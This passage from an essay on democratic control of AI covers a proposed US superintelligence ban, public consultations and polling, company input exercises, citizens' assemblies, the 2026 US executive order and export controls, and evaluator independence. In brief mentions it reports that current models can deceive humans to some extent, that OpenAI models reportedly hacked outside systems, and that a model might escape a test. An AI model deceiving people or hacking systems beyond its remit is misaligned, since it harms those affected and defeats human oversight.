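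How much the ban covers would depend on its definitions. Sanders and Casar's summary defines a superintelligent system as one that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Most people would call a system that only matches humans AGI, so the ban would cover systems well short of what is usually meant by superintelligence. The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, something existing models can already do to some extent. If the law left such terms vague, the officials who interpreted them would in effect decide which AI Americans could have.

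The department's leadership would matter for the same reason. Presidents choose the heads of cabinet departments, subject to the Senate's approval. A president who opposed the law could appoint someone to write weak rules and end the pause early. One who disliked AI could leave the rules unwritten, which would prolong the pause without a vote. A deadline for the rules, with a vote in Congress if the department missed it, would reduce this problem.

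Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies back the bill but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends in January 2027. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wants a "more measured approach". The bill would bind only people and companies under American law, so it also directs the government to seek international agreements.

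### Consulting the whole world

Hélène Landemore wants a process that isn't confined to one country. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already made the case for choosing citizens by lot. By August 2026 Landemore feared there might no longer be time to organise assemblies in person all over the world, so she proposed starting with something faster and adding slower, more careful stages later:

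1. Within months, AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI would ask their users what AI should do, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. The models would combine the answers into a draft constitution for AI and show where regions disagreed.
2. People would discuss and correct the draft with one another online, in real time, with AI systems running the discussions.
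3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, change or replace the draft.

The plan's great advantage is speed. OpenAI, Google and Meta each reach around a billion people a month, and no government or international body has ever had two-way contact with so many at once.

But a huge sample can still be biased. As an invented example, suppose that one billion of the world's eight billion people use the chatbots, and that 70% of users want AI to develop faster, compared with 40% of everyone else. The consultation would report 70% support, while the true figure would be about 44%. People who refuse to use AI, who are probably the most opposed to it, would be missing altogether.

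Landemore acknowledges the bias. She also cites an Economist investigation that found AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed, so a model summarising people's answers might distort them. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of starting again. This comparison works only if there is time to make corrections. But her reason for beginning with chatbots is that there may not be enough time, in which case a draft written by AI companies' own models would be the final version.

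The finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but campaigners and governments have cited for decades. That puts the plan at level 1, at least at first.

A month later, Landemore and Tang proposed a global assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to serve as a witness that rivals in the AI race could trust. Ordinary citizens couldn't check a data centre themselves and would depend on technical inspectors for the facts. But they could judge whether the agreed limits were acceptable and whether the inspectors had been open with them.

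Independence from governments makes the assembly more credible but less powerful. If 100 seats were shared out by population, Americans would get about four, and it is hard to imagine the US government obeying an assembly made up mostly of foreigners. Members from authoritarian countries might also fear punishment at home for what they said. Seger and colleagues note that deliberative bodies have gained some acceptance even in such countries, under the less threatening name of "deliberative governance", but a government that allows these bodies might still not tolerate being criticized in front of the world.

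Somebody would also have to pay for the assembly and write its question. Landemore's August essay describes the United Nations as the natural host for a global assembly, and the Citizens' Track on AI is already campaigning for citizen deliberation to be part of international AI governance. A UN assembly would have official standing, but governments run the UN, so they could influence the question even if they took no part in the deliberations.

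### Participation after the decision

A company could train a powerful model, promise it to investors, and only then ask the public how the model should behave. The participants would have real influence over the model's behavior, and the company could say that it had consulted the public about its AI. Their participation would then lend legitimacy to the decision to build the model, even though nobody had asked them about it.

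Companies have a motive to do this. One reason *Democratic AI is Possible* gives them for using democratic processes is that these cost much less than complying with regulation after the fact, being broken up under competition law, or losing the public's trust. The argument is meant to encourage companies, but it would appeal just as much to a company that wanted a cheap forum to keep legislators away.

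There are already grounds to be suspicious of efforts to gather public input. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of doing so. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can attract a lot of activity without giving people real influence, which they found when studying participation under the Obama administration and in Singapore. In the same series, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise a newer practice in which AI simulates what citizens would say, so the simulated participants can't object if the organisers misrepresent them.

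Even a powerless consultation can be useful if the organisers publish its results, because everyone can then compare what people asked for with what the company did. A company that wants only the appearance of consent will therefore prefer vague questions and private results.

Austin says that democratic governance of AI must be representative, transparent and accountable. A consultation can easily be representative and transparent without being accountable. One way to check for accountability is to ask, before the consultation starts, which answer would stop the organiser from doing something it already plans to do. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, a public refusal would keep the ban in place. In Landemore's global consultation, no answer would stop anything unless governments or companies had promised to act on the result, and she asks governments for that promise. Without it,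 a billion people could tell a chatbot that they don't want a more powerful model, and its developer could still release one.

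## What the public says when it is asked

Pollsters question a few thousand people at a time about AI almost every month, though their questions are simpler than Landemore's, which nobody has yet put to a billion people. In the United States the answers are mostly pessimistic, and campaigners for stricter rules often treat them as a mandate. A poll is a weak mandate because the person answering may never have thought about the subject before, hears nobody argue the other side, and gives up nothing by saying yes.

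### Polls on speed and danger

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC research centre polled 2,140 American adults, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States. Another 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), and 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that almost the same share thought the pace was too fast in February. A Fox News poll of registered voters had a similar result, although it asked about the use of AI rather than its development.

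| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Fox News, registered voters | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | – |

Pew let people say they weren't sure, and about one in six did. Compared with the AP-NORC poll, fewer people chose "about right" or "too slow", while almost the same share chose "too fast". This suggests that some of the people who say the pace is fine have no real opinion about it, but it is only weak evidence because the two pollsters asked in different months.

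In its September 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Its report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows that 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% had little or no concern.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is fair, but we can't tell from the answers how big they think the risk is. Someone could be somewhat concerned whether they put it at one in 1,000 or one in two. The 73% also may not all share Evan Hubinger's fear of losing control of AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

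Roser compared five recent American surveys to see whether the pessimism depended on how pollsters asked. He used only surveys that picked people at random, because polls that anyone can sign up for can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, a fifth of Americans under 30 agreed with a statement that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew repeated the question with a random sample, the figure was 3%.

In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap varied a lot. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives, and 34% said good and 55% said harm. The two questions differ in other ways, but the middle answer seems to attract mild optimists much more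 than pessimists. The strongest feelings were nearly all negative. In Ipsos's October survey of 2,545 adults, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

### How the wording changes the answer

In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, asked Americans whether the government's priority should be to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. International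 Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation.

These questions don't show what most Americans would give up for safety, because most already think AI is developing too fast and slower development is a second benefit to them. To find that out, a pollster has to ask about giving up something they would miss.

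The public may worry about losing to China, since 79% of the people in Gallup's survey said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might allow a country like China to take the lead. Of those voters, 43% said limited regulation was riskier, 33% said strict rules were, and 23% weren't sure.

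Asking the same people twice is a better test. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked voters about the speed of AI, told them about the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again without presenting a counterargument. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 percentage points to 33%, but half still preferred limits.

Prices matter even more when they appear on a household bill. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of people said they would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. A comparable question about safety would name a loss, such as waiting two more years for a cancer treatment, to find out how many of the 86% would still give the same answer.

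Survey results can depend as much on the answers offered as on the question. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group behind the Statement on Superintelligence, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in development until someone had proved AI safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what companies should do, only 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while another 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who support a pause when it is the only proposal evidently prefer a milder option when one is offered.

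Quinnipiac's figures also suggest that slowing AI down would win a vote against either alternative. In its poll, 47% wanted to slow down and 30% wanted to stop. Together they make up 77%, so slowing down would easily beat continuing at the present speed. Against stopping, it would start ahead and probably pick up most of the people who wanted neither. Slowing down is therefore the policy a majority is most likely to accept, even though fewer than half chose it first. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI and not stop it.

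The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked voters to choose between policies, which is a harder test of support than asking whether they agree with one. Mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. However, the institute campaigns for AI safety, and whoever writes the alternatives can make them unattractive.

Americans lean towards caution however pollsters ask the question. This is reasonable evidence against a government's claim that the public supports developing AI as fast as possible, but much weaker evidence for any particular law, because support for a pause can double or halve depending on the options a poll offers.

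### Whom people want to decide

Few Americans want AI companies to set their own limits. In Gallup's survey, only 16% thought each company should make its own rules, and in Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

But this doesn't mean that people want to decide for themselves. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, people favoured international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it. Both results fit the division of labour in which experts judge how dangerous a model is. The results give less support to a citizens' assembly, but few people know what one is, and a pollster can't easily explain it in a sentence.

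Americans also doubt the officials who would have to act for them. Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of a yearly report on AI, reports that 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI, compared with an average of 54% across the countries surveyed and 81% in Singapore.

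Public views on who should regulate AI are often inconsistent. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries. Respondents preferred that the companies developing AI regulate it, but only 21% said they trusted technology companies to regulate themselves.

### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. Gallup polled 37 countries, and in 34 of them more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25 countries, most of the adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Gallup notes that worry is high in Western countries. Nigerians were the most hopeful about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil, often because they expected economic growth and new opportunities (GZERO Media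 2026). That fits Charles Jones's view that poorer people might reasonably accept more risk.

A global vote might therefore favour speed. Suppose people in North America, the European Union, Britain, Australia and New Zealand all answered as Americans do, with "too fast" leading "too slow" by 56 points. These countries have about 12% of the world's people, so they would give "too fast" a lead of about 6.7 points in a worldwide vote. The other 88% would outweigh that lead if they favoured faster development by eight points.

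Surveys about how people feel about AI are a poor guide to how fast they want it to develop. A farmer in Nigeria could be delighted with a chatbot that identifies crop diseases and still see no hurry to build superintelligence. In a separate 21-country survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that people preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it disrupts, but this doesn't show that they would put advancing AI ahead of preventing a catastrophe.

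Other surveys found less enthusiasm for AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025 and found that no more than three in ten adults in any of them were mainly excited about AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common, and often present in the same people. Stanford HAI similarly reports that in 2025, 59% of people saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and 52% said the products made them nervous. Ipsos interviews people mainly online, and in poorer countries internet users tend to be richer, more urban and better educated than the rest of the population.

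If the right to decide belongs to everyone at risk, people who want the benefits of AI sooner could outvote Americans and Europeans. That is a problem for anyone who wants a global body to decide whether to authorise frontier AI because they expect it to refuse.

### What companies did with public input

People's opinions may change when they have time to learn about a subject, so CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gave survey respondents arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including the worry that it could give an enemy an advantage, while 74% to 81% found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty, evidently including many who had found the military objection convincing.

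AI companies have held larger exercises, though few of them involved much discussion. For Collective Constitutional AI in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 Americans who had some familiarity with AI and roughly matched the adult population in age, sex, income and region. The participants used a website called Polis to propose more than 1,000 rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote. The organisers kept the rules that had support across the groups and left out those that divided them, such as putting the common good above individual rights.

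About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one model on each set of principles. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias. Anthropic later used only one of the public's principles, which concerned disability, in a released model. Participants voted on statements without discussing them, so the results don't show what they would have thought after hearing one another out.

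OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, also in 2023, chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to test a method of consulting the public. Because the teams were building tools, the programme didn't put a single question to the public or produce a result for OpenAI to follow. The company went further in August 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible model answers to sensitive requests. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others, and rejected a few, including one that would have let models write political material tailored to particular audiences.

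Because OpenAI published a response, outsiders can see what people wanted and which requests it refused. This is better than a consultation with no published response, but OpenAI still made every decision itself.

Meta's Community Forums came closest to real deliberation. Meta ran them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using a method called deliberative polling. Organisers survey a sample of people meant to reflect the population. The participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts before answering the same questions again. According to Landemore, the first forum, in 2022, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Two more, in 2023 and 2024, each asked over 1,000 people about chatbots, including how open chatbots should be with users, how they should handle cultural differences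 and how long companies should keep data.

In the 2023 forum, participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States became somewhat more positive about AI after the discussions. They were willing to let chatbots behave like humans or remember past conversations, as long as users knew about it. Learning more about AI therefore does not always make people more fearful, though a forum about chatbots gives them little reason to think about pandemics or loss of control. Meta said the results would inform its work, but it is hard to trace any product decision to them. Landemore calls the chatbot forums one-off pilots and wants Meta to turn them into a permanent institution.

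In 2025, Anthropic reached far more people by having an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. The interviewer asked how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. These questions are useful to a company planning its products, but the interviews left out everyone who doesn't use Claude.

In all of these exercises, companies asked participants how a product should behave, but not whether the company should train a more powerful model, how much risk of catastrophe would be acceptable, or when it should stop. The exercises show that ordinary people in many countries can discuss AI sensibly and that a company can turn their answers into training data. But because the companies never asked for an answer that would require a large sacrifice, the exercises can't show whether a company would accept one.

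### Official consultations

Governments often invite anyone interested to comment on a proposed policy. Aaronson and Moreno examined three such consultations: one in Australia on responsible AI, one in Colombia on an ethical "roadmap" for AI, and one in the United States on whether to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Country | Submissions | Individuals' share | Roughly one submission per |
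|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 510 | 36% of those published | 50,000 people |
| United States | 326 | 74% | 1 million people |
| Colombia | 73 | 1% | 700,000 people |

In Colombia, academics made more than half of the submissions, and the organisers heard from only one person classed simply as an individual. Australia did more to reach people, holding 11 small meetings and a larger virtual town hall for 345 participants, but it didn't publish who attended. None of the governments advertised widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials responded to what people told them.

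Even when a policy matches the comments, the comments may not be the reason for it. Many of the Americans who submitted anonymous comments supported open models, and in July 2024 the agency that ran the consultation advised against restricting those models for the time being. But large companies also wanted this. The agency would also have been wrong to treat 326 submissions as representative of the country, because the respondents were self-selected.

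Taiwan's government has done better. In 2024 its digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and selected about 450 people for an online discussion of fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. The participants wanted platforms to verify who was paying for an advertisement and to share liability for victims' losses. Within months, parliament passed a law with similar requirements. The question was narrow, though, and almost all voters already opposed fraud. A proposal to slow frontier AI would have more powerful opponents.

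### Ireland and France

Assemblies on other subjects have taken on more divisive questions. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 had 99 ordinary members and a judge as chair. It spent five weekends on abortion, which the constitution banned in almost all cases. Members heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, and 64% of them voted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then studied the recommendations, and in May 2018 the country voted by 66% to 34% to remove the ban.

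The Irish government had little room to ignore or dilute the central recommendation, because only a referendum could change the constitution and the question was a simple yes or no. It had more room after a later assembly on gender equality, when ministers wrote their own versions of two amendments the assembly had proposed. Voters rejected both by large majorities in March 2024. An assembly of about 100 people did not bind the rest of the country, nor should it if the public is to have the final say.

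France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had a more ambitious task and a worse result. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot worked out how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially fair way. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of the 149 they made. His government dropped or weakened many more before a climate law passed in 2021. When the members met to judge the government's use of their work, they gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

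A decision about the pace of AI would resemble the French case more than the Irish vote on abortion. It would involve dozens of technical measures, each with an industry ready to argue against it, and a government could adopt only the easy ones and claim that it had listened. Supporters of an AI assembly could reduce this risk by asking it one clear question, such as whether training above a certain level of capability should need a licence, and by getting parliament to promise a vote on the answer.

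### Elections and campaign money

In a representative democracy, people can also control AI policy by voting out the politicians who get it wrong, but this requires an opponent with a different policy. The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first since AI became a major public worry, and they gave voters few clear choices about it. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI.

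Voters also weigh AI against other issues. Suppose that 70% of voters want slower AI and 10% want faster AI. If only 2% of the first group would change their vote over it, those people make up 1.4% of all voters. If 20% of the second group would do so because their jobs or investments depend on AI, they make up 2%. A politician who wants to win should then side with the 10%. A large majority in the polls can therefore have little effect on policy, and any claim to a mandate is weaker when the issue matters little to most voters.

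Party loyalty could also change the majority itself. In a YouGov (2026) poll at the turn of May and June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, after Trump had spoken against slowing down, AP-NORC's figures were 76% and 54%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also from September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The pollsters used different methods, so part of the change may not be real. If the change is real, some voters are taking their view of AI from the party they are supposed to instruct.

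The AI industry has spent heavily to influence elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Marc Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports AI safeguards. A winning campaign for the House of Representatives typically spends about $3 million, so either sum could strongly influence a handful of races. Voters who want stricter rules could benefit from Anthropic's money, but the company would still have chosen which kind of stricter rules to support.

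The advertisements these groups buy don't have to mention AI. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Advertisements against him attacked his former job at Palantir because the company works for the immigration authorities. The result of a race fought over such issues is poor evidence of what voters think about AI. The money can still influence policy, because other legislators will notice that a colleague was targeted for sponsoring an AI law.

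Voters have had a more direct say over data centres, which Ortutay and Sanders describe as prominent in several major races. People can see the building and read the electricity bill, and a local council can often refuse permission. But the council decides only where the computers will stand, because the company can train the same model at a data centre in the next county.

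## Who decides now, and when a few may decide for everyone

At the end of 2026, the leaders of a few companies decide which models to train, and local councils have no say. In the United States, a few federal officials have also begun to influence who gets a finished model and when.

### Inside the companies

Each frontier developer writes its own safety rules, which set out how dangerous a model must be before the company adds protections or withholds the model. The company also judges whether a model has reached that threshold, and it can change the threshold. State transparency laws require developers to publish their rules but leave these judgements to them.

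In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR could publish its disagreement, but only Anthropic could act on it. A company's leaders can also ignore their own staff. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

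The one-page accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September calls for independent board oversight, so it matters who chooses the boards. Fortune described Anthropic's unusual arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), after the company filed to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only after the number of co-founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days.

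This structure makes it harder for investors to force Anthropic to rush out a model, which is good for safety. But it also protects the company from the public. People who thought Anthropic was taking too much risk could not outvote the founders or remove the trustees. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

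### The US arrangement of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires the director of the National Security Agency to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and officials help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence.

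Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Fable had been out for three days and the two sides disagreed about a suspected way around its safeguards. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Tech Policy Press reports that Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer. They returned on July 1, after 19 days.

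OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 on June 26, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026), of the progressive Center for American Progress, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had already made a similar criticism in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which described the order as establishing involuntary preapproval.

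The legal basis is weak. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing system without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. The Commerce Department instead used export law, and Congress has exempted most decisions under that law from the usual judicial review. The law firm DWT (2025) explains that the administration also issued an order in December 2025 that aims to override or penalise state AI laws it considers burdensome.

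Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and in November they were still refusing to release information about it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives a hypothetical example of what such secrecy could hide. Before an election, the administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model and leave out the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, and the article says the action against Mythos may have been justified. But outsiders can't tell a justified intervention from an abuse if they don't know the rules.

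### The case for letting a few decide

Some decisions can't wait for a vote. If a model escapes from a test, someone has to act within hours. Lawmaking may also be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Secrecy is sometimes necessary too. Publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, and a developer that finds a flaw in widely used software should tell the people who can fix it before making the flaw public.

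A skilled official can also see a danger that voters in a referendum would miss. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a drug reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she found the safety data inadequate. The manufacturer pressed her repeatedly, but she held out until doctors elsewhere linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States.

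Democracies sometimes delegate power because they don't trust themselves to use it well. A government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates, which can lift the economy before the vote and raise prices after it. Many countries therefore let an independent central bank set them. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. A politician could be similarly tempted to rush out a popular AI model and leave the danger to a successor.

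These are good reasons to delegate, but they assume that the few want roughly what the public wants. Suppose a body has to decide whether to release a model. Let *e* be its chance of judging the facts correctly, and *a* the share of cases in which, if it knew the facts, it would want the same decision as the public. It then makes the decision the public would want with probability

$$ae + (1-a)(1-e)$$

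The second term covers cases in which the body wants the wrong thing but misjudges the facts, so that its two errors cancel out. If a legislature shares the public's aims and judges the facts correctly with probability *l*, the expert body does better when

$$a > \frac{l+e-1}{2e-1}$$

If experts are right 90% of the time and legislators 70%, delegating to the experts serves the public better only when their aims match the public's in more than 75% of cases. Raising the experts' accuracy to 99% lowers that threshold only to about 70%. If their aims match the public's in just half of cases, the public gets the decision it wants half the time, however skilled the experts are. Lobbying can also separate legislators' aims from the public's, which would make delegation more attractive, but the case for rule by a few would still depend heavily on keeping their aims close to everyone else's.

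### Five conditions for delegation

Central banks and drug regulators suggest how to do this.

- **A public mandate.** Someone entitled to decide for the public has to hand over the power. Without that step the few have simply taken it, however well they use it.
- **Stated goals.** People can't tell whether a body shares their aims unless they know what it is trying to do. The British government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2%, and the Bank's governor has to explain any miss of more than one percentage point in a public letter.
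- **Disclosure.** People need enough information to see whether the body is pursuing its goals. Some of it can come late. The US Federal Reserve, for example, publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years.
- **Independence from those regulated.** A body that depends on a company for money, jobs or information may come to share the company's aims.
- **The power to revoke.** If the other protections fail, the public or its representatives must be able to overrule the body, replace its leaders or take back its power.

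Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that independent bodies should not make major choices about a society's values or about who gains and who loses. This is another reason to leave the threshold for acceptable AI risk to elected politicians.

The comparison with central banks is imperfect because an AI regulator's failures would be harder to detect. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so the public can soon tell if a central bank is doing badly. A regulator that tolerated a 1% yearly risk of an AI catastrophe would probably look successful for ten years or more. A body that regulates catastrophic risk therefore has to disclose how it reaches its decisions, because the public can't judge it by its results alone.

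### Mandate and the problem of slow legislatures

AI companies are legally free to build models, but nobody authorized them to decide how much danger other people should accept. OpenAI agrees in its blueprint for a federal law that such decisions should be made by representative government, "not by private companies acting alone". The US government has a better claim to decide, because voters elected the president and Congress passed the export control law. But Congress wrote that law to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, and using it to decide when Americans may have a new model greatly stretches that mandate.

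Amodei argues against rushing to legislate. He says that governments have grave powers they usually should not use hastily, and that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. In 2023 and 2024 it was also unclear what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. Lovely quotes him in February 2026 saying that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but that he "wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow".

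These are good arguments against writing technical tests into a statute, because the tests would soon be out of date. They are much weaker against a short law that sets who decides, for what purpose and under whose supervision, since legislatures delegate precisely because they are slow. Congress can also move quickly when it wants to. It created the Transportation Security Administration about ten weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, though speed did not guarantee a good agency.

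By June 2026 Amodei himself wanted a regulator that could block dangerous models. It would be based on the Federal Aviation Administration, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. This plan would meet the mandate condition if Congress passed it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the plan as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

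### Goals and disclosure

Companies do better on stated goals than one might expect, because they publish safety rules that list which abilities would call for more protection. But they can rewrite those rules. The federal threshold is classified, and the order's test covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not meet the threshold. In Tech Policy Press, a critic of the framework suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing a simple screen, such as an amount of computing power, so that developers at least know whether they are under review.

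Outside evaluators also disclose some information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic may remove any non-public information from these, but METR may say that it has done so and whether the findings depend on what was removed. For its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

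The public therefore knows roughly where the gaps are in METR's assessment, but not in the unpublished federal framework. Readers of the assessment still have to trust METR about what was left out. Congress could reduce that reliance without exposing trade secrets by letting a government inspector read the full version and report to a committee behind closed doors.

### Independence, and what went wrong at Enron

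Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, replies that bank supervisors have influence only because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn similar salaries from people invested in Anthropic are not independent, but if they earn a fifth as much for similar work, he expects many of them to apply for jobs at the company they are checking. He sees a closer precedent in Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

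Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR has too few staff for the task. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks if the staff who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal standard of independence for auditors, all of METR would probably have to step aside.

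Anthropic's criteria for evaluators address part of this problem. Under these criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially, as Andersen did. But a rule about money does not prevent an evaluator from going easy on friends or a future employer.

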